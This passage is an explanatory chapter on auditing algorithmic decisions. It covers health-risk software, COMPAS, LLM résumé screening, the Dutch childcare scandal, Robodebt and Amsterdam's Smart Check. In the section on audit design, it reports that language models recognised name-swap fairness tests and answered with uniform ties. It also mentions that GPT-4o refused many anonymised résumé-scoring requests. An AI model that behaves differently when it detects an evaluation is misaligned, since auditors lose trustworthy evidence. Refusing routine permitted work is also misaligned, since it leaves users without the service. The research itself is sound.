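A refused applicant can learn from the lender's letter which facts counted against them, but not what the lender was trying to achieve or whose losses it was prepared to accept. Few organisations write such priorities down, and a system can serve priorities that nobody chose on purpose. But outsiders can often work out a system's priorities from how developers built it and whom it selects.

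In the loan example, values enter through the target variable, the inputs, the threshold and how errors are distributed across groups. Each needs its own check, because a lender could choose a sensible threshold for a model that predicts the wrong thing.

### What the model predicts

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

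The software didn't use race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at any given score. For example, they had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes.

The gap came from the target variable. The software predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients get less care because of poverty, mistrust and the way doctors treat them. An accurate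 prediction of cost therefore makes them look healthier than they are.

The check compares the two groups at the same score:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Here R is the score and Y is what the score is supposed to track. The equation roughly holds if Y is cost but fails if Y is illness. Anyone using this check first has to decide what the programme is for.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

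| Target | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. The company that made the software repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

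In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which gives a rough idea of how far the original ranking was from one based on illness.

Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

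A lender can run the same kind of experiment. Suppose some borrowers pay a late fee every few months but never default. A model trained to predict profit will favour them, while one trained to predict financial hardship will not. If the lender trains both models and lists the applicants whose results differ between them, it can see who gains and who loses from its choice of target.

### What the inputs stand in for

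The lender's formula deducts a point for each home move and does not use ethnicity as an input. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority whose members often have to rent on short leases. Of these 200, 100 moved once in the past year, as did 80 of the other 800. The deduction lowers minority applicants' scores by 0.5 points on average and everyone else's by 0.1. Minority applicants are a fifth of all applicants but more than half of those who lose a point.

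If a lender's system uses applicants' home moves, and these carry information about a protected trait, they are a proxy for that trait. An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict the trait from the inputs. Finding one doesn't prove the lender is acting unfairly, because income may also differ between the groups and the lender has an obvious reason to ask about it. The auditor also needs to know what the input adds to the lender's predictions.

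Suppose that 12% of majority applicants who moved later default, compared with 6% of those who stayed put. Among minority applicants the rate is 6% either way, because they mostly move when a lease runs out. The deduction for moving is then a mistake for minority applicants, and the lender should want to correct it even if it cares only about money. If instead moving predicts default equally well in both groups, the lender has a business reason to count it, and someone has to judge whether that reason is good enough. If refitting the model without home moves hardly changes its accuracy but halves the gap in approvals, the deduction is hard to defend.

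Ferrara (2026) proposes two further tests in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. One checks whether a ranking is still related to the protected trait among people who match on every relevant fact on file. If minority applicants rank lower than others with the same income and payment record, those facts can't explain the gap.

The other test looks for unequal treatment that equal approval rates hide, as in Popoola and Sheppard's example. The tester trains a second model to guess each person's group from the feature attributions for their decision. If the guesses are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently. The points formula fails this test, since the share for home moves would often reveal an applicant's ethnicity. But the lender applies the same formula to everyone, which some people would call equal treatment,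 so people will still disagree about whether the difference the test detects is wrong.

### What the threshold costs, and whom

Suppose the lender uses a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repayment, p. Let D be the loss from a default and G the loss from refusing someone who would have repaid. Approving the loan risks losing D with probability 1 − p, and refusing it risks losing G with probability p. The lender should approve if

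$$p\,G > (1-p)\,D, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{D}{G}$$

For the lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment, this gives a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the lender treats one default as being as bad as refusing four good borrowers. At a threshold of 90% the ratio is 9, and at 95% it is 19.

These numbers depend on whose losses the lender counts. If it earns €500 on a good loan and loses €2,000 on a bad one, a threshold of 80% maximizes its profit. But a good borrower who is refused also loses something, perhaps the car they need to get to work. If the lender counted that as another €500, the ratio would drop to 2 and the threshold to about 67%. Applicants whose chances of repaying lie between 67% and 80% are refused because the lender leaves their losses out of the calculation.

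A lender that uses a points formula may never have stated a probability of repayment. An auditor can estimate the probability at the cutoff from past borrowers who scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score. If 95% of them repaid, the lender has been acting as if a default were 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If its accounts show that a default costs only 4 times as much, the lender is turning away people it could profitably lend to, and the auditor can ask why.

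The same comparison can reveal a double standard. If 90% of narrowly approved borrowers in one group repaid, but only 80% in another, the lender held the first group to a higher standard. The auditor should compare only borrowers near the threshold, because the average repayment rate for all approved borrowers also depends on how many very safe applicants each group has. That average can differ between groups even when the lender holds everyone to the same standard.

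Sometimes a threshold reflects a budget rather than a judgement about errors. The hospital's cutoff at the top 3% probably depended largely on how many patients its nurses could look after. A lender with money for only 1,000 loans also has to set a cutoff. In these cases the auditor learns more from how the system ranks people than from the threshold.

### Why fairness measures conflict

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a tool courts used to predict rearrest, also compared its errors by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, about 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with similar scores were rearrested at similar rates. Both measures of fairness are reasonable,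 but COMPAS did well on Northpointe's and badly on ProPublica's.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Precision, v, is the share of people flagged as high risk who are rearrested. The miss rate, m, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool didn't flag. The false alarm rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool did flag. The group's base rate, r, is the share of all its members who are rearrested.

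In a group of 1,000 people, the tool correctly flags 1,000 × r × (1 − m). Correct flags make up a share v of all flags, so there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − r) people who are not arrested again gives

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

Suppose that in both groups a tool has a precision of 0.6 and misses 40% of true cases, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

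| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False alarm rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk label, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of true cases. To lower the first group's false alarm rate to 10%, the tool could wrongly flag only 50 people in that group. At the same precision, it could then correctly flag only 75 and would miss 85% of true cases. If it still correctly flagged 300, its precision would rise to 86%, and a high-risk label would be correct more often in the first group than in the second.

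Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool that makes errors can satisfy all of these criteria when groups differ in how often their members reoffend. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and about 39% of white defendants were rearrested.

Somebody therefore has to choose between equal precision and equal false alarm rates. Equal precision matters most to a judge, who needs a label to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who wouldn't have reoffended cares most about the chance of being wrongly labelled. A court could equalise the false alarm rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

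The base rates may mislead, because they measure arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Part of the conflict between the measures may then come from using arrests as the target variable.

An auditor checks how errors are distributed across groups by calculating all three rates for each group, then asks the decision-maker which of them it tried to equalise, and why. A lender can't supply all the figures, since it sees repayments only from people it approved. Auditors often use selection rates instead. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

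Ferrara warns that fixed cutoffs like this one ignore group size. If the lender approves half of all applicants whatever their group, the approval rate in a group of 20 will still fall below four fifths of the overall rate about 13% of the time by chance. But a lender that approves 50% of one group and 42% of another passes the rule with a ratio of 0.84, even though chance would almost never produce a gap that large with 2,000 people in each group. A statistical test that accounts for group size would avoid both mistakes and show when a group is too small to support any conclusion.

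### Inferring priorities from who gets help

If an agency puts one family ahead of another, it may value that family more, or it may expect the help to do that family more good. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to tell these apart. They treat a policy as if it ranked households by

$$w_i \times \Bigl(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\Bigr)$$

Here Δv is how much the help would improve outcome j for household i, such as its food spending or its children's health. The weight b is how much the policy values that outcome, and a is the value it places on helping a household regardless of the measured effects. The weight w is how much the policy values this kind of household.

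Suppose there is only one outcome and a is zero. Helping household A would do 30 units of good and helping household B would do 10, but the agency ranks them equally. Then 30 times A's w must equal 10 times B's w, so the agency values A a third as much as B. If it had weighted them equally, it would have ranked A far ahead.

Björkegren and colleagues tried the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. Officials had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 only in 2000, so the researchers could compare the two groups and estimate who benefited most. They then searched for the weights that made the programme's actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

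The programme ranked indigenous households well above others with similar characteristics, but the payments also did more for them. After accounting for this larger benefit, the ranking implied that the programme gave indigenous households about 16% less weight than others, with a plausible range of 4% to 20% less. It gave extra weight to households that were poorer, larger or less educated. It also valued outcomes differently than the families did, which suggests that it was partly trying to change their choices.

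The researchers could also work out which households would have come first under other priorities. An official who cared only about school attendance should have put richer households first, and one who cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first. People can then debate what the money is for instead of who deserves it.

The method needs good estimates of who benefits, ideally from an experiment. It also needs some trait that changes how much a household gains but that officials had no reason to favour, such as the mix of boys and girls in the family. If the analyst leaves out a trait that influenced the ranking, the result can be misleading. For example, racial bias could look like a preference for a certain income level. The weights describe the policy and may not match what officials intended. Officials who believed that indigenous families would gain less than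 they actually did might have meant to value them more than the weights suggest.

### Paired audits of language models

When an employer uses a language model to screen applications, an auditor can test the model without waiting to see how anyone performs in the job. In a paired audit, the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another cue, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. Researchers have long used this method on human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African American names. With a model, an auditor can test thousands of such pairs in a day.

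*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. A gap that small would rarely matter to a strong candidate, but it could decide between two who are nearly level. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made little difference. Removing the name eliminated almost the whole gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests.

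Removing names worked there because nothing else in the paired résumés differed. Real résumés contain other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. Within each job, the versions differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies they listed. The 18 models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details with few mistakes. Languages revealed ethnicity, and hobbies and activities revealed gender.

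The clues also affected the models' choices. When models compared each version with a plain résumé, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Versions that suggested a Chinese man ranked first most often, and those that suggested Indian or Malay candidates tended to rank last. Asking the models to give reasons before choosing raised the average gap to 7.2 points, though the gap narrowed for some models.

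An employer might reasonably treat a robotics club as evidence of a candidate's skills. To test whether this explained the models' preferences, Tan and colleagues changed only the language listed on the résumés, for jobs that didn't require any particular one. The version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models they tested. The résumés used deliberately stereotyped clues, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to real applicants. But the experiment shows that an employer can't assume a model is fair just because the names have been deleted.

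### How the audit can decide the result

Audits of the same model can disagree because they measure different things. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, yet most of them recommended lower pay for women. Auditors who looked only at hiring would therefore have disagreed with those who looked only at pay about which gender the models favored.

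A test can also change several cues at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. The male versions got estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher, but they also described the candidate with words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns in 300 résumés, the male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. A reader who saw only the overall gap could easily have attributed all of it to the name.

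In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested how much the format of an audit matters. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. Earlier research on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. In the new test, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

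Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. In standardised units this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of ethnicity on rankings. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so position mattered about as much as ethnicity, and perhaps more. If an auditor always listed the man first, the preference for the first candidate would look like a bias towards men.

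The models also detected the usual kind of audit. Given four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, they ranked all four equal every time, and when asked about the purpose of the request, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The results were similar when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

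Vohra and Ravikiran nearly drew a wrong conclusion in one part of their study, where rewording the question seemed to bias the models against Black applicants by 0.32 points. The groups had been assigned different applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

They also planted artificial gaps in the data to test their method. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The audit is therefore good evidence against large biases linked to names, and weaker evidence against small ones. It doesn't contradict the Singapore study, which used other cues and other models. A model may have learned to avoid bias based on names and still react to a language or a hobby.

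### Comparing stated values with behaviour

Organisations often say what they value, and an auditor can turn such a statement into testable predictions. Suppose the lender says it cares only about repayment. Then applicants who narrowly pass should repay at the same rate in every group. Changing the ethnicity on a test application shouldn't change the score, and removing home moves from the model should make it less accurate. If the lender fails one of these tests, either its statement is false or its system doesn't do what the lender wants.

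Instructions to a model also only state values, and its decisions may not reflect them. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models about 10,000 real applications with the personal details masked, and told them in capital letters not to judge candidates by race or other protected traits. Eight of the nine still fell below the four-fifths ratio for race. This wasn't a paired audit, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the candidates. The researchers also work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its own product came out best, so employers have reason to treat that ranking with caution until someone without a stake in it repeats the test.

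A mismatch between what a system's owners say and what the system does doesn't show bad faith. The company behind the health software could reasonably have thought that cost was a good measure of need, and it helped to look for a better one once it saw the results. An auditor who finds a mismatch can report which priorities the system serves without claiming to know what its owners wanted. The owners then have to change the system or defend what it does.

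### What an outside auditor needs to see

Outsiders can't do most of these checks. Obermeyer and colleagues note that independent researchers usually have to guess why a commercial system produces a gap, because they can't see its data or its target. Obermeyer's team could explain the gap in the health programme only because they had the software's inputs, scores and target, and the patients' later medical records. With the scores alone, they might have noticed that few Black patients qualified, but not that those who missed out were sicker.

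The table shows what each further kind of access makes possible for the lender's auditor.

| What the auditor can see | What they can check |
|---|---|
| Decisions and each applicant's group | Selection rates |
| Also the inputs and scores | Proxies, and gaps between people with similar files |
| Also who later repaid | Precision, and the standard applied at the threshold |
| Also the model, to run test cases | The effect of changing one detail |
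| Also the target variable and training data | Who would be approved under a different target |

Even the data for the first row can be unavailable, since privacy law may restrict collecting information on ethnicity. The third row covers only people who got a loan.

For a language model, the auditor needs the exact instructions the employer uses and the format in which the model receives candidates' details. A model that treats candidates alike when it rates them one by one may not when it ranks them in a list. The auditor should also mix test applications with real ones, without telling the people who run the system which are tests, so that neither they nor the model can give the tests special care.

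## What efficiency has cost in privacy, fairness and dignity

Organisations have good reasons to automate decisions. Once a lender has built a scoring system, each extra application takes seconds and costs almost nothing to process. The system also gives two applicants with identical files the same score, which two loan officers might not, and it sometimes makes fewer mistakes than they do.

The best-known evidence of fewer mistakes comes from bail, where American judges have to predict what defendants will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict this from past cases in New York City. Like lenders with rejected applicants, they couldn't know what jailed defendants would have done if released. So they started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to pick the riskiest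 of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as stricter judges did. In this simulation, the algorithm cut crime (mostly failing to return to court) by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. It could instead have jailed about 42% fewer people with no rise in crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues think judges did worse partly because they mistook noise for signal. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges’ decisions about bail* adds that a judge can find out that releasing someone was a mistake, but never that jailing someone was, and this may push judges towards harshness. Still, the result comes only from a simulation, and the algorithm counted only what it was built to predict, while a judge may care about other things, such as whether the defendant will lose a job.

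Based on the figures in Baesens and colleagues' 2026 comparison of loan models, a lender that refused 1,000 flagged people would turn away about 80 fewer good customers if it used the best opaque model instead of logistic regression.

Averages like these leave out how an organisation treats people affected by its software's errors. This mattered a great deal in the Netherlands and Australia, where governments wanted to save money on benefits.

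### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit. It scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used a few dozen indicators, including whether a parent had a second nationality. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found that nobody told them why a score was high.

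The tax office hoped to find incorrect claims without having staff check every file. *Unprecedented injustice*, the Dutch House of Representatives' report of the first parliamentary inquiry, describes how the government's focus shifted from paying the benefit between 2005 and 2008 to tackling fraud and improper use from 2009. The 2010 coalition agreement brought a tougher policy.

Over six years the Dutch tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It stopped their benefits and demanded back every euro it had ever paid them, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. For example, a parent who had received €9,000 and couldn't prove that they had paid €200 of their own share could owe the full €9,000. The authorities also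 took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), though that number doesn't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

The tax office gave up both equal treatment and privacy. It should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the Dutch privacy regulator called the office's use of nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper".

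People outside the government noticed the pattern. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost the benefit, and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official was keeping records on parents with two nationalities. Both went to the regulator, according to DutchNews.nl (2019), and the news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw then reported on its investigation. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The regulator later imposed a record fine, but a lawyer at Pinsent Masons doubted how meaningful it was, since taxpayers' money went back into the general budget.

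An explanation would have exposed part of the scandal. If the tax office had told parents in a letter that a second nationality had raised their score, any lawyer would have recognised the problem. But the office could also have told them, truthfully, that a signature was missing. The daycare centre needed no explanation because it could see what had happened to many parents at once.

Explaining the model would not have changed the rule that a small mistake cost a family everything. The rule came from law and policy, and the tax office had applied it for years before introducing the model in 2013. The model mainly helped decide which families the policy hit. A second inquiry reported in 2024, and its first conclusion, in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht*, is that bad choices in making and carrying out the law laid the foundation for much of the misery. The inquiry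 blamed all three branches of government, including the courts, according to the House's *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

### Robodebt in Australia

The central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was the income averaging described earlier, which treated people as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. The scheme used no machine learning. A Royal Commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

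The government had long compared the income people declared when claiming benefits with the income employers reported to the tax office. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatches by hand, choosing the files most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. It could go faster because recipients now had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier or accept the averaged figure.

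The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through that scheme. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. When people didn't make contact, the system averaged their incomes. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

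The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in debts, but this could not undo all of the harm. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records the prime minister reading from the commission's report, which said that the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence, and that the commission knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters.

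Robodebt also lost money. It cost about A$971 million to run and wind back and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new class action settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. These amounts would bring the net loss to about A$1.1 billion.

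The system violated both the law and the principle that whoever claims a debt has to prove it. By law, benefits depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. The system also added a 10% penalty on the assumption that people had failed to report a change in income, although averaging their income couldn't show that they had.

Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated. One sentence would have been enough: "We divided your income for the year by 26." Adding it would have cost almost nothing, and anyone who had worked for only half the year would have seen the mistake. This makes Robodebt the strongest of these cases for a right to an explanation.

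But many people understood the problem, and the scheme continued anyway. The government's own lawyers had raised it in 2014, before the scheme began. By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting false debts, and the national body for welfare charities had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging didn't prove them. The department corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. It didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court.

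Officials also misled those who could have stopped the scheme. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (NACC 2026), one intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission didn't refer either for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

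Freiesleben and colleagues would class an averaged income as a wrong input, which is the simplest ground for overturning a decision. But to overturn one, people needed payslips from employers who had sometimes gone out of business, and the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. For this reason, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more than explanations. It called for a clear path to review, a plain-language account of how automated decisions work, published rules that independent experts can check, and a body with the power to audit them.

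### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam's officials knew about the childcare scandal when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would replace the caseworker who first decides which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

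Amsterdam followed most of the advice in the previous sections. It chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that people can read as a set of curves. The model used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city tested it for bias, consulted outside experts, and gave journalists the code. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the journalists then ran their own tests.

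The first version flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often. Whether it was biased against them depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last a bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch, and a gap like that is bound to make the measures conflict. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

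It did so by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, those with a Western nationality counted for more and those with a non-Western nationality for less. The reverse applied to applicants who hadn't needed investigation. When the city retested the model, the gap had almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row had grown, and so had a gap between parents and people without children, which the city hadn't looked for.

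In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time people faced real investigations. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding those who warranted investigation, although internal tests had suggested it would be 20% more accurate. The bias had also reversed, so Dutch applicants and women were now more likely to face a needless investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November.

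The model probably flagged too many applicants because the city had trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were justified. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, which among the training cases means about a 56% chance of deserving investigation. If only 7% of real applications deserve investigation and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this.

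The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot included 800 of each and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap could easily be due to chance. Chance would be a less likely explanation if it wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women. The city couldn't rule out discrimination, and officials who wanted another year of testing didn't get it.

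An explanation of an individual decision wouldn't have exposed any of this. Anyone with access could read the model's curves, but they contained no rule about women or Dutch citizens. The city found the problem by counting mistakes in each group, and the journalists found the problem affecting parents the same way. Public disclosure didn't reveal it either. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still says it treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do.

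When the city tested caseworkers' past decisions, it found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check pointed out that by ending the pilot, the city had chosen to go back to the caseworkers' process. The city had planned a report on caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since 2022. They argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better software couldn't have met this objection, because it was to the policy itself. But efficiency and privacy don't always conflict. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, and a model that chose well whom to visit would invade fewer people's privacy.

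### Explanations, noise and private data

Even a lawful and carefully tested system has to trade some of one value for more of another. For example, an explanation can reveal information about other people. In the fetal age study described earlier, clinicians saw training images that the model had compared with their patient's scan. A lender that explained a refusal this way would show the applicant a former borrower's file.

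Counterfactuals can also leak information in a less obvious way, by giving clues about who was in the training data. Freiesleben and colleagues cite work by Martin Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel on the privacy risks of recourse. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the cases it learned from, so people in the training data often need a larger change to get a different result. Suppose 60% of them need a large change, compared with 40% of other people. If someone thought a neighbour was equally likely to be in the data or not, learning that the neighbour needed a large change would make them 60% sure that the neighbour was. That matters a lot if the data cover only patients with a certain disease, but hardly at all if they cover all of a bank's customers.

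Answers to test queries also reveal the model. The lender's points formula has three weights and a constant, so four well-chosen queries are enough to work it out exactly. Stewart's proposed limit of 50 queries would let someone work out any weighted sum of up to 49 inputs. A model made of a thousand decision trees would take far more queries, so the models that most need explaining are also the hardest to copy.

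Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that withholding explanations can weaken privacy. People can't give informed consent if nobody can tell them what a system might infer from their data, and an organisation that doesn't know what its data could reveal can't guarantee anonymity.

A common technical protection is to add random noise. Differential privacy is a standard that limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of a published result, to a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. To publish a count, such as the number of defaults in a group, an organisation can add noise with a typical error of

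$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.5, the noise that differential privacy adds to a count of defaults is typically about 2.8 people, whatever the size of the group. In a group of 2,000 borrowers, that changes the default rate by about 0.14 percentage points. In a group of 50, it changes the rate by 5.7 points, enough to make a true rate of 10% look like 4% or 16%. The same privacy protection produces an error 40 times as large in the small group's rate.

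Training a model with noise has a similar effect. The usual method also limits how much any one record can influence the model, and unusual records would have influenced it most. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that models trained this way lost more accuracy on groups with few examples, including darker-skinned people in a system that classified faces by gender.

### Why fairness tests need sensitive data

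An auditor has to know people's ethnicity to count mistakes by ethnicity. The Dutch tax office's records of second nationality show why privacy law restricts such information, but anyone who wanted to prove that the office was discriminating would have needed the same records.

Guessing people's groups, for instance from their names, makes discrimination look smaller than it is. With two groups of equal size, if a share e of each ends up in the wrong one by chance,

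$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If 20% of the guesses are wrong, a true gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6.

Amsterdam found a partial solution to the conflict between privacy and outside auditing. European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only totals for eight demographic divisions. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could become a template for auditing public systems. But the process was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. When the city reran parts of the analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its own results.

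### What fairness costs in accuracy

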